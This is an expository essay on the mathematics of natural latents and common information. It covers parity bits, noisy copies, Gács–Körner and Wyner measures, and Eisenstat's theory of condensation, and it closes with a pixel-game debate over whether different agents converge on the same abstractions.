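For most sequences with 1,400 heads, both programs are close to the shortest possible, so they compress the flips by about the same amount. But the total in the first program does not correspond to the running count in the second. With a total of 1,400 heads, the running count after 1,000 flips might be 690 or 710, and a running count of 700 at that point wouldn't determine the total either.

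The translation theorem applies only to parts of a model that meet its conditions. The running count after 1,000 flips is a mediator between the two batches, so it must determine any natural latent over them. The total is not a mediator, because given the total, the number of heads in one batch determines the number in the other, just as the energy of one half of an insulated box determines the energy of the other half once the box's exact energy is known. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the first program's total, even though that program compresses the flips as well as the second one does. Making the parts of different programs correspond takes a requirement beyond compression, such as the one in Eisenstat's theory of condensation that every subset of the data be recoverable from few bits.

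## Parity bits and noisy copies

Any data with an informative recoverable latent can also be compressed. The reverse is false, as two very small datasets show.

### From redundancy to compression

Suppose each of n parts reveals a latent variable Λ exactly, and Λ has h bits of entropy. Separate encodings of the parts must each include Λ, but a joint encoding needs to include it only once, which saves at least (n − 1)h bits.

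In symbols, Λ is a function of each Xᵢ, so H(Xᵢ) = h + H(Xᵢ|Λ). For all the parts together, H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = h + H(X₁, …, Xₙ|Λ), which is at most h + Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ). Subtracting gives:

Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≥ (n − 1)h

If Λ also mediates between the parts, the saving is exactly (n − 1)h. If each part leaves up to ε bits of uncertainty about Λ, the guaranteed saving falls by at most nε bits.

For example, suppose 100 patches of a photograph each reveal which of eight equally likely colours a bicycle is. The colour has 3 bits of entropy, so encoding the patches together saves at least 297 bits. It saves more if neighbouring patches also share a shadow. For the random string written twice, n is 2 and h is 600 MB, so the saving is 600 MB, as found earlier.

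These savings are averages over the data that a source might produce. Dennett's criterion applies to a single dataset, and a program that compresses it must also include instructions for finding Λ in each part. Those instructions have a fixed length, so they stop mattering once there are enough samples from the same source.

### Three bits with an even sum

Two fair coin tosses give two random bits, X₁ and X₂. Let X₃ be their sum modulo 2, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The four possible triples, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are equally likely, and each contains an even number of 1s. Engineers call X₃ a parity bit. Some storage systems keep the parity bits for two disks on a third, so that if any one of the three fails, the system can rebuild it from the other two.

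Storing the three bits together takes 2 bits instead of 3, so a million triples compress from 3 million bits to about 2 million. Yet the three bits have no natural latent. Any two of them are independent, so only a constant can be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. But a constant does not mediate between the three bits, because any two of them determine the third.

The essay *natural latents the concepts* gives three flips of a coin with an unknown bias as another example without a natural latent. If every bias is equally likely, the flips have a joint entropy of about 2.79 bits, so they compress slightly, but a single flip gives too little information about the bias. Longer runs of flips solve that problem. More triples don't help with parity, because a million values of X₁ are still independent of the matching million values of X₂.

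Could parity satisfy weak redundancy, the weaker condition that the die's bias nearly met? This condition, which *calculating natural latents via resampling* describes as relatively general, lets an observer use all the parts but one.

Any two parity bits determine the whole triple, so every function of the triple meets the weak condition. But only the whole triple also mediates. Suppose some value of Λ left both 000 and 011 possible. X₂ and X₃ could then each be 0 or 1, and if they were independent given that value, 001 would be possible too, but its sum is odd. Each value of Λ must therefore identify a single triple, so the latent discards nothing and isn't an abstraction.

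Under weak redundancy, Te Sun Han's inequality still guarantees a compression saving of at least h/(n − 1) bits, compared with (n − 1)h under the stronger condition. For parity, h is 2 and n is 3, so the guaranteed saving is 1 bit, which is exactly what the triple saves.

### Recognizing a dog from its atoms

A comment on *natural latents the concepts* raises the same difficulty for everyday concepts. A single atom could belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so no single atom is enough to identify a dog. Larger chunks would often be enough, especially if they contained DNA. But the commenter imagines a precisely engineered nanomachine in which the position of one appendage is compatible with either travelling or extracting resources, so it may be impossible to tell from any small piece what the whole machine is doing.

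In a reply, a researcher working on the theory agrees that recovery from every atom is too strict. Weak redundancy is too lenient, though, because we can recognize a dog with far more than one atom missing. The researcher considers a condition in between, under which most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough. The simplest version of this condition fails because parity tricks can spread a message over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. The researcher suggests that this requires enormous variables, so limiting their size might make the condition work.

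That limit seems unlikely to be enough. Adi Shamir's 1979 method can divide a 10-bit secret among 1,000 people so that any 20 together can recover it, but any 19 learn nothing about it. Each person holds only 10 bits. Even given the secret, the shares are far from independent, because any 20 of them determine the rest.

### A copy with errors

Now let X be a fair bit and Y a copy of it that has a 10% chance of being wrong. The entropy of the error is 0.47 bits, so X and Y have 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of mutual information. Together they take 1.47 bits to describe instead of 2, so a long series of such pairs can be compressed.

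Information theorists have two classic measures of what X and Y have in common, and neither equals 0.53 here. Péter Gács and János Körner proposed one in 1973, and Aaron Wyner proposed the other in 1975. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, compare them:

- Gács–Körner common information, K(X;Y), is the largest entropy of any variable that is both a function of X and a function of Y.
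- Wyner's common information, C(X;Y), is the smallest amount of information about the pair, I(X,Y;Λ), that any mediator Λ can carry.

Gács and Körner's measure uses the redundancy condition, and Wyner's uses the mediation condition.

For the noisy copy, K is 0 because all four combinations of X and Y sometimes occur. If f(X) must always equal g(Y), then f(0) has to equal both g(0) and g(1), and so does f(1). Both functions are therefore constant.

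Wyner's best mediator is a hidden fair bit, W. X and Y are separate copies of W, each with a 5.3% chance of being wrong, so they differ from each other 10% of the time. W carries 1 + 0.469 − 2 × 0.298 ≈ 0.87 bits of information about the pair.

A mediator for a single pair, however, must have an entropy of more than 0.87 bits. W has an entropy of 1 bit, some of which carries no information about X or Y. *Exact Common Information* (2014) defines common entropy as the smallest entropy of any mediator. For the noisy copy, it is about 0.99 bits. One mediator that achieves this has two values. When it takes the first, with probability 4/9, both bits are 1. When it takes the second, each bit is independently 0 with a probability of 90%.

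Wyner's 0.87 is a rate for long series of pairs. Suppose a broadcaster sends the X values to one receiver and the Y values to another, using one line that reaches both and a private line to each. The three lines must carry at least 1.47 bits per pair in total. To reach that minimum, the broadcaster must put at least 0.87 bits per pair on the common line, which leaves 0.30 for each private line. Wyner's measure is also the amount of common randomness that two separate machines need to produce such pairs with almost the right probabilities. Yu and Tan (2018), in *On Exact and ∞-Rényi Common Informations*, prove that getting the probabilities exactly right takes more.

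### Approximation helps only when errors are rare

K would be 1 bit if Y were a perfect copy, but it is 0 even with an error rate of one in a billion. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that Gács and Körner's measure is discontinuous in this way, whereas Wyner's is continuous.

The tolerance ε in the natural latent test avoids the jump. If Y is wrong one time in a million, X mediates exactly, and Y leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about it. At 10%, the errors are large compared with the 0.53 bits that the pair shares:

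| Candidate | Unknown given X (bits) | Unknown given Y (bits) | Still shared given the candidate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| X itself | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Wyner's hidden bit, W | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

A thousand independent pairs share a thousand times as much information, but for these candidates the errors are also a thousand times as large. With batches of coin flips, the errors stay roughly constant as the shared information grows.

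In the problem that Yu and Tan (2022) call non-interactive correlation distillation, in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, two observers each try to distil one bit from a long series so that their answers agree. One sees only the originals and the other only the copies. Hans Witsenhausen's work from 1975 implies that if each observer's answer must be 0 half the time and 1 half the time, they can agree at most 90% of the time, however many pairs they have. They can reach that limit by each reading out the first bit.

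The limit comes from maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. It is 0.8 for this pair and for a series of any length. Two balanced bits with a correlation of 0.8 agree (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the time.

### When an exact natural latent exists

The two measures always satisfy K(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C(X;Y). If X and Y each take finitely many values, an exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. If Λ meets the redundancy condition, then I(X;Y) = H(Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ). If Λ also mediates, the last term is zero, so H(Λ) = I(X;Y). Λ is then both the largest recoverable latent, as Gács and Körner require, and a mediator with the least possible information.

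| Pair | K (bits) | I (bits) | C (bits) | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent fair bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | a constant |
| A fair bit and a perfect copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | the bit |
| A fair bit and a copy with 10% errors | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 | none |
| Two bell-curve measurements with a correlation of 0.99 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | none |

Wentworth and Lorell describe the condition for an exact natural latent to exist as independence given the value of a deterministic constraint. In an example from Karakasis and Saad, two camera systems at a road junction label the same objects using different sets of labels. Where one system reports "car", the other may report "sedan" or "SUV". The finest labels on which both can always agree are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". Agreement on these three classes is the deterministic constraint. The class is an exact natural latent if,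 within each class, one system's label gives no further information about the other's.

Unless the parts are completely independent, an exact natural latent requires some combinations of observations to be impossible. For example, a "person" in one system can never be a "light vehicle" in the other. Measuring instruments usually make errors that leave every combination possible, even if some are very unlikely. Exact natural latents are therefore rare in real measurements, and most cases need the approximate version of the test.

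Adding parts drives the two measures further apart. K can only fall, because a variable must also be recoverable from each new part. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes this as a property that any reasonable definition of common information must have. But Wyner's measure, which *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) extends to more parts, can only rise, because a mediator must also explain every dependence that a new part adds.

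For example, each pair among three friends might share a secret that the third doesn't know. Each secret is an exact natural latent between the two friends who share it. No information is common to all three, so K is 0 for the group, while C is the total information in the three secrets. Parity is a more extreme case because C is 0 for any two of the bits but 2 bits for all three, so an observer who only compares bits two at a time will find no dependence to explain.

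### Shared and jointly held information

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, names these differences. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundant information, which either source provides alone; information unique to the first source; information unique to the second; and synergistic information, which only the two together provide.

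If the target is X₃ and the sources are X₁ and X₂, neither source alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is available only from both sources jointly. The redundancy condition requires the opposite, that all the information about the latent be shared.

The noisy copy is harder to decompose. With Wyner's hidden bit as the target, X and Y each carry 0.70 bits about it alone and 0.87 together. That gives three equations for four unknown amounts. If none of the amounts can be negative, the shared information could be anything from 0.53 to 0.70 bits, and the jointly held information anything from 0 to 0.17. Fixing the values requires a further definition of shared information, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the many competing proposals. Suñé and Martínez avoided this open problem by using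 conditional complexity.

Their own test for individual patterns also has trouble with information that variables carry only jointly. Suppose the dataset is a long series of X₃ values, written twice. Neither the matching series of X₁ values nor the matching series of X₂ values shortens the dataset's description on its own, so the test counts neither as informative. Yet a very short program could reproduce the whole dataset from both series together.

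Jointly held information may matter a lot in practice. According to *Defining Unique, Redundant, and Synergistic Quantum Information* (2026), partial information decomposition was motivated partly by the perhaps vague intuition that high-level information in neural networks should be more than the sum of what individual neurons carry. If that is right, a search for natural latents that treats single neurons as the parts would miss such information. Researchers would have to use groups of neurons instead, and their choice of groups could affect what they found.

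### Does the test miss real structure?

The rule that every triple has an even sum is a real regularity by most standards. It saves a third of the storage and lets an engineer rebuild a lost disk. An observer who applies the natural latent test to the three bits would miss the rule, which seems to count against the test.

Which bit is the natural latent depends on how an observer groups them. If X₁ and X₂ together form one part and X₃ the other, X₃ is an exact natural latent. The other two groupings give X₂ and X₁ instead. These three latents are pairwise independent, so they aren't relabellings of a single concept. One scientist could take X₁ and X₂ as basic and derive X₃, while another takes X₂ and X₃ as basic and derives X₁. Their predictions would be identical and their descriptions equally short. If objective concepts don't depend on such choices, the test should not favour any of the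 bits, and it doesn't.

The even-sum rule does not depend on which bits are basic. The natural latent test misses it because an observer who is certain of the rule has nothing to infer, like someone who already knew the random string. If a coin toss instead determines whether all the triples in a file have even or odd sums, any single triple reveals the result, and the triples are independent given that result. The rule is then an exact natural latent, with whole triples as the parts. The natural latent test therefore finds the regularity only if the observer starts out unsure of the rule and compares triples instead of bits, whereas the compression test has neither requirement.

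The noisy copy also allows several choices of mediator. X mediates between X and Y, and so do Y and Wyner's hidden bit. The mediator with an entropy of 0.99 bits has a mirror image, with 0s and 1s exchanged, that is just as small. An agent who uses X cannot calculate Y with certainty, and an agent who uses Y cannot calculate X with certainty, even though their models make the same predictions. Both agents can agree that X and Y share 0.53 bits of information, but the pair does not single out one variable as what X and Y share.

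Sometimes, though, there really is a hidden bit, as when a transmitter sends W to several receivers, each of which has a 5.3% chance of getting it wrong. The data cannot distinguish W from the other mediators if there are only two receivers, but they nearly can if there are three. Karakasis and Saad describe a condition due to Joseph Kruskal under which a mediator with a given number of values is unique except for its labels. Three such receivers satisfy it for two-valued mediators, so two agents who each assumed a two-valued hidden cause would have to agree on how often it was 1 and how reliable each receiver was. W still fails the redundancy condition, because any one receiver leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it.

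This seems to be a real omission, but it depends on the agents assuming that the cause has only two values. An agent without that assumption could memorize what the first two receivers heard and use that as a mediator.

Adding receivers removes the problem. If ten receivers form two groups of five, each group leaves only about 0.008 bits of uncertainty about W, so W is a good approximate natural latent between the groups. W failed the test earlier because each part revealed too little about it. Adding parity triples never has this effect, because any two of the three bits remain as good a starting point as any other two.

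## Clustered points and the theory of condensation

The random string written twice has no natural latent when an observer cuts it into six blocks, because no single variable covers all three identical pairs. Three separate variables, one for each pair, would explain the file perfectly.

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation allows many latent variables, each helping to explain a particular subset of the data. Like Dennett's criterion, it judges a description by its length. But Eisenstat wants the description to be short for every part of the data someone might look up, not just for the whole, and proves that observers who achieve this must have corresponding latent variables.

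### Notebooks at an information desk

In *Condensation*, Harwood (2026) explains that the joint entropy of several variables is a lower limit on the average length of any code that describes them all. A good compression program gets close to this limit, but usually by mixing together information about all the variables. In a review of the theory, also called *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski gives the example of a birdwatcher who keeps a diary in an efficient code. The code may be no help if the birdwatcher later wants to know about one visit by one bird.

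Demski compares condensation to running an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk looks up the answers in a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and efficiency depends only on how much text the clerk fetches.

Suppose two of the questions are about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, both of which use differential equations. If each notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, the clerk has to carry that chapter twice for a visitor who asks both questions. If one notebook covers everything, the clerk has to carry far too much for a visitor who asks only one. The best solution is a separate notebook on differential equations with both tags.

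In the mathematical version, the answers are variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls the given variables. Each notebook is a latent variable Y_S, where S is its set of tags. The latents with tag i must together determine Xᵢ. For a set of questions Q, the clerk fetches every Y_S with at least one tag in Q.

The simple score for Q is the sum of the entropies of these latents. The conditioned score is usually lower, because it counts only what each latent adds to those that have all its tags and more:

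score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | every Y_T with T ⊋ S), summed over each S that overlaps Q

For example, the fluid mechanics notebook need not explain differential equations, because the clerk always brings the notebook on that subject too.

No score can be lower than H(X_Q), the entropy of the answers. If the conditioned score equals H(X_Q) for every Q, the condensation is perfect. The six blocks have a perfect condensation, with A1 tagged for the first and fourth blocks, A2 for the second and fifth, and A3 for the third and sixth. Looking up the first block requires 200 MB. Adding the fourth requires nothing more, and adding the second requires another 200 MB. If one latent held all of A, every question would require 600 MB.

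### Thirty-six points on a map

A richer example has 36 points in a plane, which form four clusters. The clusters form two groups of two, and the centres of the clusters in each group are fairly close together. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how different models of these points compare. It leaves out the shapes for now and treats the plane as a grid of 65,536 cells, so stating one point's position takes 16 bits. The grid is divided into 256 regions, each with 16 districts of 16 cells. Each group occupies a random region, which takes 8 bits to state. Each of its clusters occupies a random district of that region, which takes 4 more bits, and each point occupies a random cell of its cluster's district, which takes another 4. Each cluster has nine points, and the points are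 numbered cluster by cluster. The observer knows which points belong together but not where they are.

Here are four ways to model the points:

- A separate model stores the position of each point on its own.
- A sequence model, also called an autoregressive model, predicts each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model predicts words. What is new in the first point gets all 36 tags because it helps to determine every later point. What is new in the second gets 35 tags, and so on.
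- A single-vector model draws one random vector and converts it into all 36 points at once, as some image generators do with pixels. The vector has all 36 tags.
- A hierarchical model has a latent for each group's region, one for each cluster's district, and one for each point's cell. Each has tags only for the points it affects.

Their conditioned scores, in bits, are:

| Question | Minimum | Separate | Sequence | Single vector | Hierarchical |
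|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the first point? | 16 | 16 | 16 | 176 | 16 |
| Where is the last point? | 16 | 16 | 176 | 176 | 16 |
| Where are the first two points? | 20 | 32 | 20 | 176 | 20 |
| Where is the first point of each cluster? | 48 | 64 | 144 | 176 | 48 |
| Where are all 36 points? | 176 | 576 | 176 | 176 | 176 |

Three of the models describe the whole dataset in 176 bits, so total length cannot distinguish between them. Only the hierarchical model reaches the minimum for every question. The sequence model does well on early points, but finding the last one requires fetching everything.

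The conditioned score also doesn't depend on how the hierarchical model encodes a district. If the model used a full grid reference instead of the district's place within its region, the district would take 12 bits on its own. The simple score for one point would rise from 16 to 24 bits, but the conditioned score would stay at 16 because the clerk already has the region.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a different way to judge a division into concepts by description length. It counts "excess information", roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately instead of describing the whole. The separate model has excess information because it repeats the region and district 36 times. But cutting the random string A into three pieces creates almost no excess, wherever we make the cuts. Unlike condensation, this measure depends only on the total,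 so it cannot show whether a particular question can be answered using few bits.

### When perfect condensation is possible

Suppose Y_Q is the collection of latents that the clerk fetches for Q. The amount by which the score exceeds its minimum has two parts:

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = H(Y_Q | X_Q) + D_Q

The first part is the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains once the answers are known. For the sequence model and the last point, this is 160 bits. The second part, D_Q, measures any dependence between latents that the latents with more tags do not explain. Neither part can be negative, so a perfect condensation requires both to be zero for every question.

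Eisenstat's theorem on perfect condensation restates this as two conditions. Each latent must be recoverable from any one of the variables it has a tag for, and the latents must be independent except for what they inherit from latents with larger sets of tags. The first is the redundancy condition, applied to each latent over its own variables. The second is a version of mediation for a whole hierarchy.

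Wentworth and Lorell include the redundancy condition in their definition, but in condensation it follows from how much information the clerk fetches to answer a question about a single variable. If the clerk fetches no more than H(X₁) to look up X₁, the fetched latents can't contain anything that X₁ does not reveal. Mediation follows similarly from questions about several variables, because the clerk has to fetch some information twice if the shared latents don't explain all the dependence between the variables. With only two variables, the latent that has both tags in a perfect condensation is exactly a natural latent.

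The original 36 points don't meet these conditions exactly. The clusters have no sharp edges, so one point gives a good but imperfect estimate of its cluster's centre. It also gives little information about the shape. But if the three shapes are equally likely, the shape has only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy, so uncertainty about it can add at most that much to a score.

The three parity bits are much further from a perfect condensation. Storing each bit separately is ideal for questions about one or two bits, but a question about all three takes 3 bits when the minimum is 2. We could instead store only X₁ and X₂, tag both for X₃ as well, and have the clerk calculate X₃ from them. The question about all three then takes 2 bits, but so does the question about X₃ alone, where the minimum is 1.

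Demski traces this kind of failure to a quantity called interaction information. For three variables, it is:

H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁, X₂) − H(X₁, X₃) − H(X₂, X₃) + H(X₁, X₂, X₃)

In a perfect condensation of three variables, the entropy of the latent with all three tags must equal the sum of the variables' individual entropies, minus the sum of their pairwise joint entropies, plus the joint entropy of all three. Entropy cannot be negative, but for the parity bits this formula gives 3 − 6 + 2 = −1, so they have no perfect condensation. Condensation therefore does not fully handle the same jointly held information that natural latents fail to capture.

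### What two observers must share

Suppose two observers have different perfect condensations of the same variables and make the same predictions. For any set of variables, each observer can collect all the latents tagged with every variable in the set, including those with other tags. Eisenstat proves that each observer's collection determines the other's.

The theorem applies to collections of latents because single latents need not match. If one observer records a district by its place in the region and another by its full grid reference, the second observer's district latent can't be worked out from the first's alone. Someone who also knows the region can translate either way.

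The proof repeats the argument behind Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem. Let C be the first observer's latent for the district of the first cluster. Points 1 and 2 each reveal C, and the latents they share in the second observer's model mediate between them, so those latents determine C. Repeating the step with point 3 leaves only the latents that all three points share. After all nine points, only the latents tagged for the entire cluster remain, and they still determine C.

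Eisenstat's objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8) extends this to imperfect condensations. Most of what one observer files under a set of variables can be recovered from what the other files under that set or similar sets. The second observer's collection may have to be somewhat larger because information can leak into neighbouring latents. The remaining uncertainty is at most the sum of two errors: how poorly the chosen samples of data reveal the first observer's latents, and the unexplained dependence between the second observer's latents at each step. A proof with many steps therefore gives a weak guarantee, so it helps to use a few large samples of points instead of many single points.

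Eisenstat has since described a property called almost perfect condensation. A large enough sample of the variables a latent affects must reveal it, but each variable alone need not. The latents must also be nearly independent apart from the hierarchy, and there must not be too many of them. For example, suppose there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the total from rolling two of them. One total gives little information about either die, but enough totals reveal the bias of each.

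If the latents are also well separated, meaning that any two affect noticeably different sets of variables, two observers' latents should match one to one. Without that separation, each latent in one model is still nearly determined by a small group of latents in the other. Eisenstat thinks such theorems can be proved but wants less artificial examples to apply them to.

### One condensation, many natural latents

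Any natural latent can be turned into a condensation. We give the natural latent Λ every tag, and store each part Xᵢ in a latent with only its own tag. In the exact case, a question about the parts in Q costs:

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ) = H(Λ) + H(X_Q|Λ) = H(X_Q)

The first step uses mediation, and the second uses the redundancy condition. If each condition has an error of at most ε bits, no score is more than 2ε above its minimum. The uniqueness of natural latents is then a special case of the objectivity theorem.

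In the other direction, a good condensation contains a weak natural latent for any subset of the variables. It consists of all the latents tagged for more than one variable in the subset. An observer can recover it from all but one of the subset's variables, as weak redundancy requires. It becomes an ordinary natural latent if the latents shared by all the subset's variables account for everything that any of them share.

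The hierarchical model of the simplified map therefore gives different natural latents for different sets of points:

| Points compared | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Two from the same cluster | their region and district (12 bits) |
| One from each cluster in a group | the region (8 bits) |
| One from each group | only a constant |
| All 18 in a group | none |

In the last row, the region and both districts together form a weak natural latent but not an ordinary one, because a point in one cluster does not reveal the other cluster's district.

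The same method explains why the random string written twice gave such different answers for different divisions. If we treat every digit of the file as its own variable, a perfect condensation has one latent for each digit of A, tagged with the two places where that digit appears. For any division of the file into two parts, the natural latent consists of the latents with one tag in each part. One condensation gives all the earlier answers for two-part divisions, so an observer who starts with fine-grained variables doesn't have to commit to a single way of grouping them.

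### Random walks and magnets

Clusters are an unusually favourable case because the points, clusters and groups have clearly different sizes. A random walk, such as 1,000 steps taken left or right at random, has no such levels. One observer summarizes the walk by its position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and keeps halving the intervals. Given the position at step 500, the first half of the walk is independent of the second, so the hierarchy explains all the dependence between the latents.

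Another observer makes the first cut at step 480, which works just as well because nothing about the walk favors step 500. The position at step 480 predicts the position at step 500 with a typical error of about 4.5 steps. Adding the position at step 520 reduces the error to about 3.2 steps, and adding the positions at steps 496 and 504 reduces it to about 1.4. A few of the second observer's latents therefore nearly determine one of the first observer's, but no single one can replace it.

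Magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism may behave similarly. In the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, each atom points up or down. Near this critical temperature, large regions of "up" contain islands of "down", which contain smaller islands of "up", and so on, with no typical size. Physicists study such systems using renormalization, which replaces each block of atoms with a single summary variable. They can choose the blocks in many ways. Eisenstat would like to know what the objectivity theorem implies about two such choices, but it is not yet known whether they also correspond few-to-one.

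Everyday objects may have the same problem. Suppose one latent gives a tree's rough position and outline, another gives the details of a branch, and the data are the colours of points in a scene. If the branch is tiny, a sample of points that misses it will still reveal the tree's outline. But if the branch is a third of the tree, a sample that misses it may not reveal the outline, and the two latents are no longer well separated. Eisenstat sees some reason to think that many visual scenes have no almost perfect condensation, even under a more flexible definition that accounts for how the sampled points are spread out.

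This would significantly limit the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in its strongest form. Two minds could share nearly all their information about a landscape and translate for each other, yet have no word-for-word dictionary. The temperature of a gas does not have this problem because it is the same for a wide range of chunk sizes.

### What the observer still supplies

The observer has to supply the list of given variables, which can even be concepts the observer has already accepted. Demski prefers to think of them as questions of interest rather than raw observations, and explains that Eisenstat avoided calling them "observable variables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme.

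If a perfect condensation exists, the observer doesn't have to say how often each question will come up, because the same notebooks are best for every question. These frequencies do matter for the parity bits. An observer who usually asks about single bits should store all three separately, while one who usually asks for all three should store two and calculate the third. Goals therefore affect which latents are best only when no single set minimizes the reading needed for every question, though goals may already have influenced the choice of variables.

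According to Demski, Eisenstat wants a theory of what agents have in common, and thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski replies that the mathematics of condensation does single out a correct set of latents, up to relabelling, when its conditions hold. Both views seem right, since that set is correct only relative to the given variables.

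Condensation can also be applied to individual datasets, which brings it closer to Dennett's criterion. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a main program that draws on a list of strings, and scores a set of observations by the total length of the strings needed to reproduce it. For an image of two red squares, one string might describe red squares in general and two others the particular squares. The strings needed to reproduce every pixel of one square are then close to the minimum length, but reproducing a single pixel requires the same strings, which are long for so little data.

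This version does badly on a random sequence in which 70% of the digits are 1s. Each digit has only 0.88 bits of entropy, but a separate string for it must be at least 1 bit long. Grouping the digits would save space but make it harder to look up just one. The essay suggests a remedy, credited to Eisenstat, in which the main program assigns probabilities to the strings, so that a 1 takes about 0.51 bits and a 0 about 1.74. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the individual version also depends on the choice of programming language.

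### Is redundancy a rival to compression?

In condensation, the description length needed to answer every question at once is that of an ordinary compressed description. Also requiring answers to smaller questions makes shared information recoverable from each of the places it affects. On this account, efficient description requires redundancy in Wentworth and Lorell's sense when an observer must also be able to answer local questions from short descriptions.

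But the argument depends on visitors asking several questions at once. In the simplified map, the separate model already gives the position of any one point in 16 bits, the minimum. If every visitor asked about just one point, there would be no reason to create a latent for a district or region. Demski finds this assumption hard to justify except by its results. The rule that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag also seems artificial to Demski, who would rather let the clerk decide what to fetch.

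Demski suggests counting how much an observer must store as well as how much it must retrieve. An observer who cares only about storage should compress everything together, while one who cares only about retrieval should compress each answer separately. Shared concepts would be useful to an observer who gives some weight to both. That seems a more realistic reason for a mind to have them, since storing all 36 points separately takes 576 bits and storing them hierarchically takes 176. The best set of concepts would then depend on the relative importance of storage and retrieval, which may differ between a brain and a data centre. Condensation would still ignore the time it takes to work out an answer from the notebooks.

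## A pixel game played for different goals

If the best concepts depend on how much an observer can store, two systems could watch the same world and end up with different concepts. The 2024 essay *Abstractions are not Natural* uses a small game to make this argument against the natural abstraction hypothesis, and adds that the best concepts also depend on the observer's goals.

The board is a six-by-six grid. Each cell is black or white, and the player can see them all. At each step, the player can move a cursor to a neighbouring cell or flip the colour of the cell under it. After a million steps, the player scores one point for every black cell in the top half and one for every white cell in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random arrangement.

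### Three programs

A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly without any abstraction by using a lookup table that treats every cell separately. One instruction covers the case where the cursor is on the first cell and that cell is white, another covers the same cell when it is black, and so on, for 72 instructions in all.

A program that has to be short can sort the cells into two groups, flipping white cells in the top half and black cells in the bottom half. Four instructions and a definition of the halves then replace the 72. "Top half" is an abstraction because it keeps one fact about the cursor's position and discards the rest. Stating which half the cursor is in takes 1 bit, compared with about 5.2 bits for its exact position.

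A third player sees the same board and is under the same pressure to keep its program short, but earns points for black cells in the inner 4 × 4 square and white cells on the outer rim. Its program needs "inner square" and "outer rim" but not "top half".

The two players' concepts have zero mutual information if the cursor is equally likely to be in any cell. The inner square covers 16 of the 36 cells and 8 of the 18 in the top half, which is the same proportion, so learning which half the cursor is in gives no information about whether it is in the inner square. Anyone who knows the cursor's row and column can still work out both.

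### Similar systems or a shared world?

The game is a thought experiment, but the essay also gives a few examples from outside it. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue, while an otherwise identical system with a colour camera may. Honeybees recognize a dance that means there is nectar about 40 metres away. People could learn what the dance means only after researchers who wanted to understand bees had studied them for years, so human and bee minds did not converge on this concept by default.

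The essay concludes that when systems share abstractions, this is "almost entirely due to similarities present in the systems themselves". A defender of the hypothesis could answer each example by adding a condition, until the hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. According to the essay, this comes close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which systems share abstractions if they are identical in every respect.

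It also reports researcher Alex Altair's suggestion that small changes to a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, while large changes to its abstractions would require enormously different goals. Whether the pixel game is a counterexample depends on how one measures the difference between goals. The two scoring rules reward the same colour in only 18 of the 36 cells, no more than two random pictures would match on average, but the rules differ by just a phrase or two when written in words.

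### Wentworth's reply

In a comment on the essay, Wentworth accepts only one of the four conditions, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. In Wentworth's view, they don't need similar senses, constraints or goals, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they may have to be before they converge. Wentworth says that one of the most standard ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different constraints or goals don't converge.

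There is a qualification. The environment, constraints and goals must reward fairly general-purpose ability, and the systems must actually acquire it.

Wentworth argues that reasoning that is both correct and efficient uses natural abstractions. A system can reason correctly without a given abstraction by working at a lower level, but that could take exponentially more computation or training data. If it uses an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, its predictions will be wrong.

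Under the hypothesis, each environment also has a specific, discrete set of these abstractions. A fully general system must be able to use nearly all of them, though it may learn some only when it needs them. Narrower or weaker systems typically use a subset, and similar senses or goals make their subsets more alike. The hypothesis therefore predicts that even weak systems will not use a continuum of slightly different abstractions.

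The lookup table fits this account well. It is correct but long, though its length is hard to notice on such a small board. With a thousand rows and a thousand columns, the table would need two million instructions, while the short program would still need four. The two short programs are harder to reconcile with the account, because both are correct and they use unrelated concepts.

### What a random board contains

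Suppose a separate coin toss sets the colour of each cell when the board resets. The cells are then independent, so under Wentworth and Lorell's conditions the only natural latent is a constant. The board also has no pattern under the compression test, because a random board takes 36 bits to describe on average.

We could instead treat successive moments as the parts. A cell that nobody flips has the same colour at the next step, so its colour is a natural latent between the two moments. This division gives us the colours of up to 36 individual cells, which all the players can use, but it does not give us "top half".

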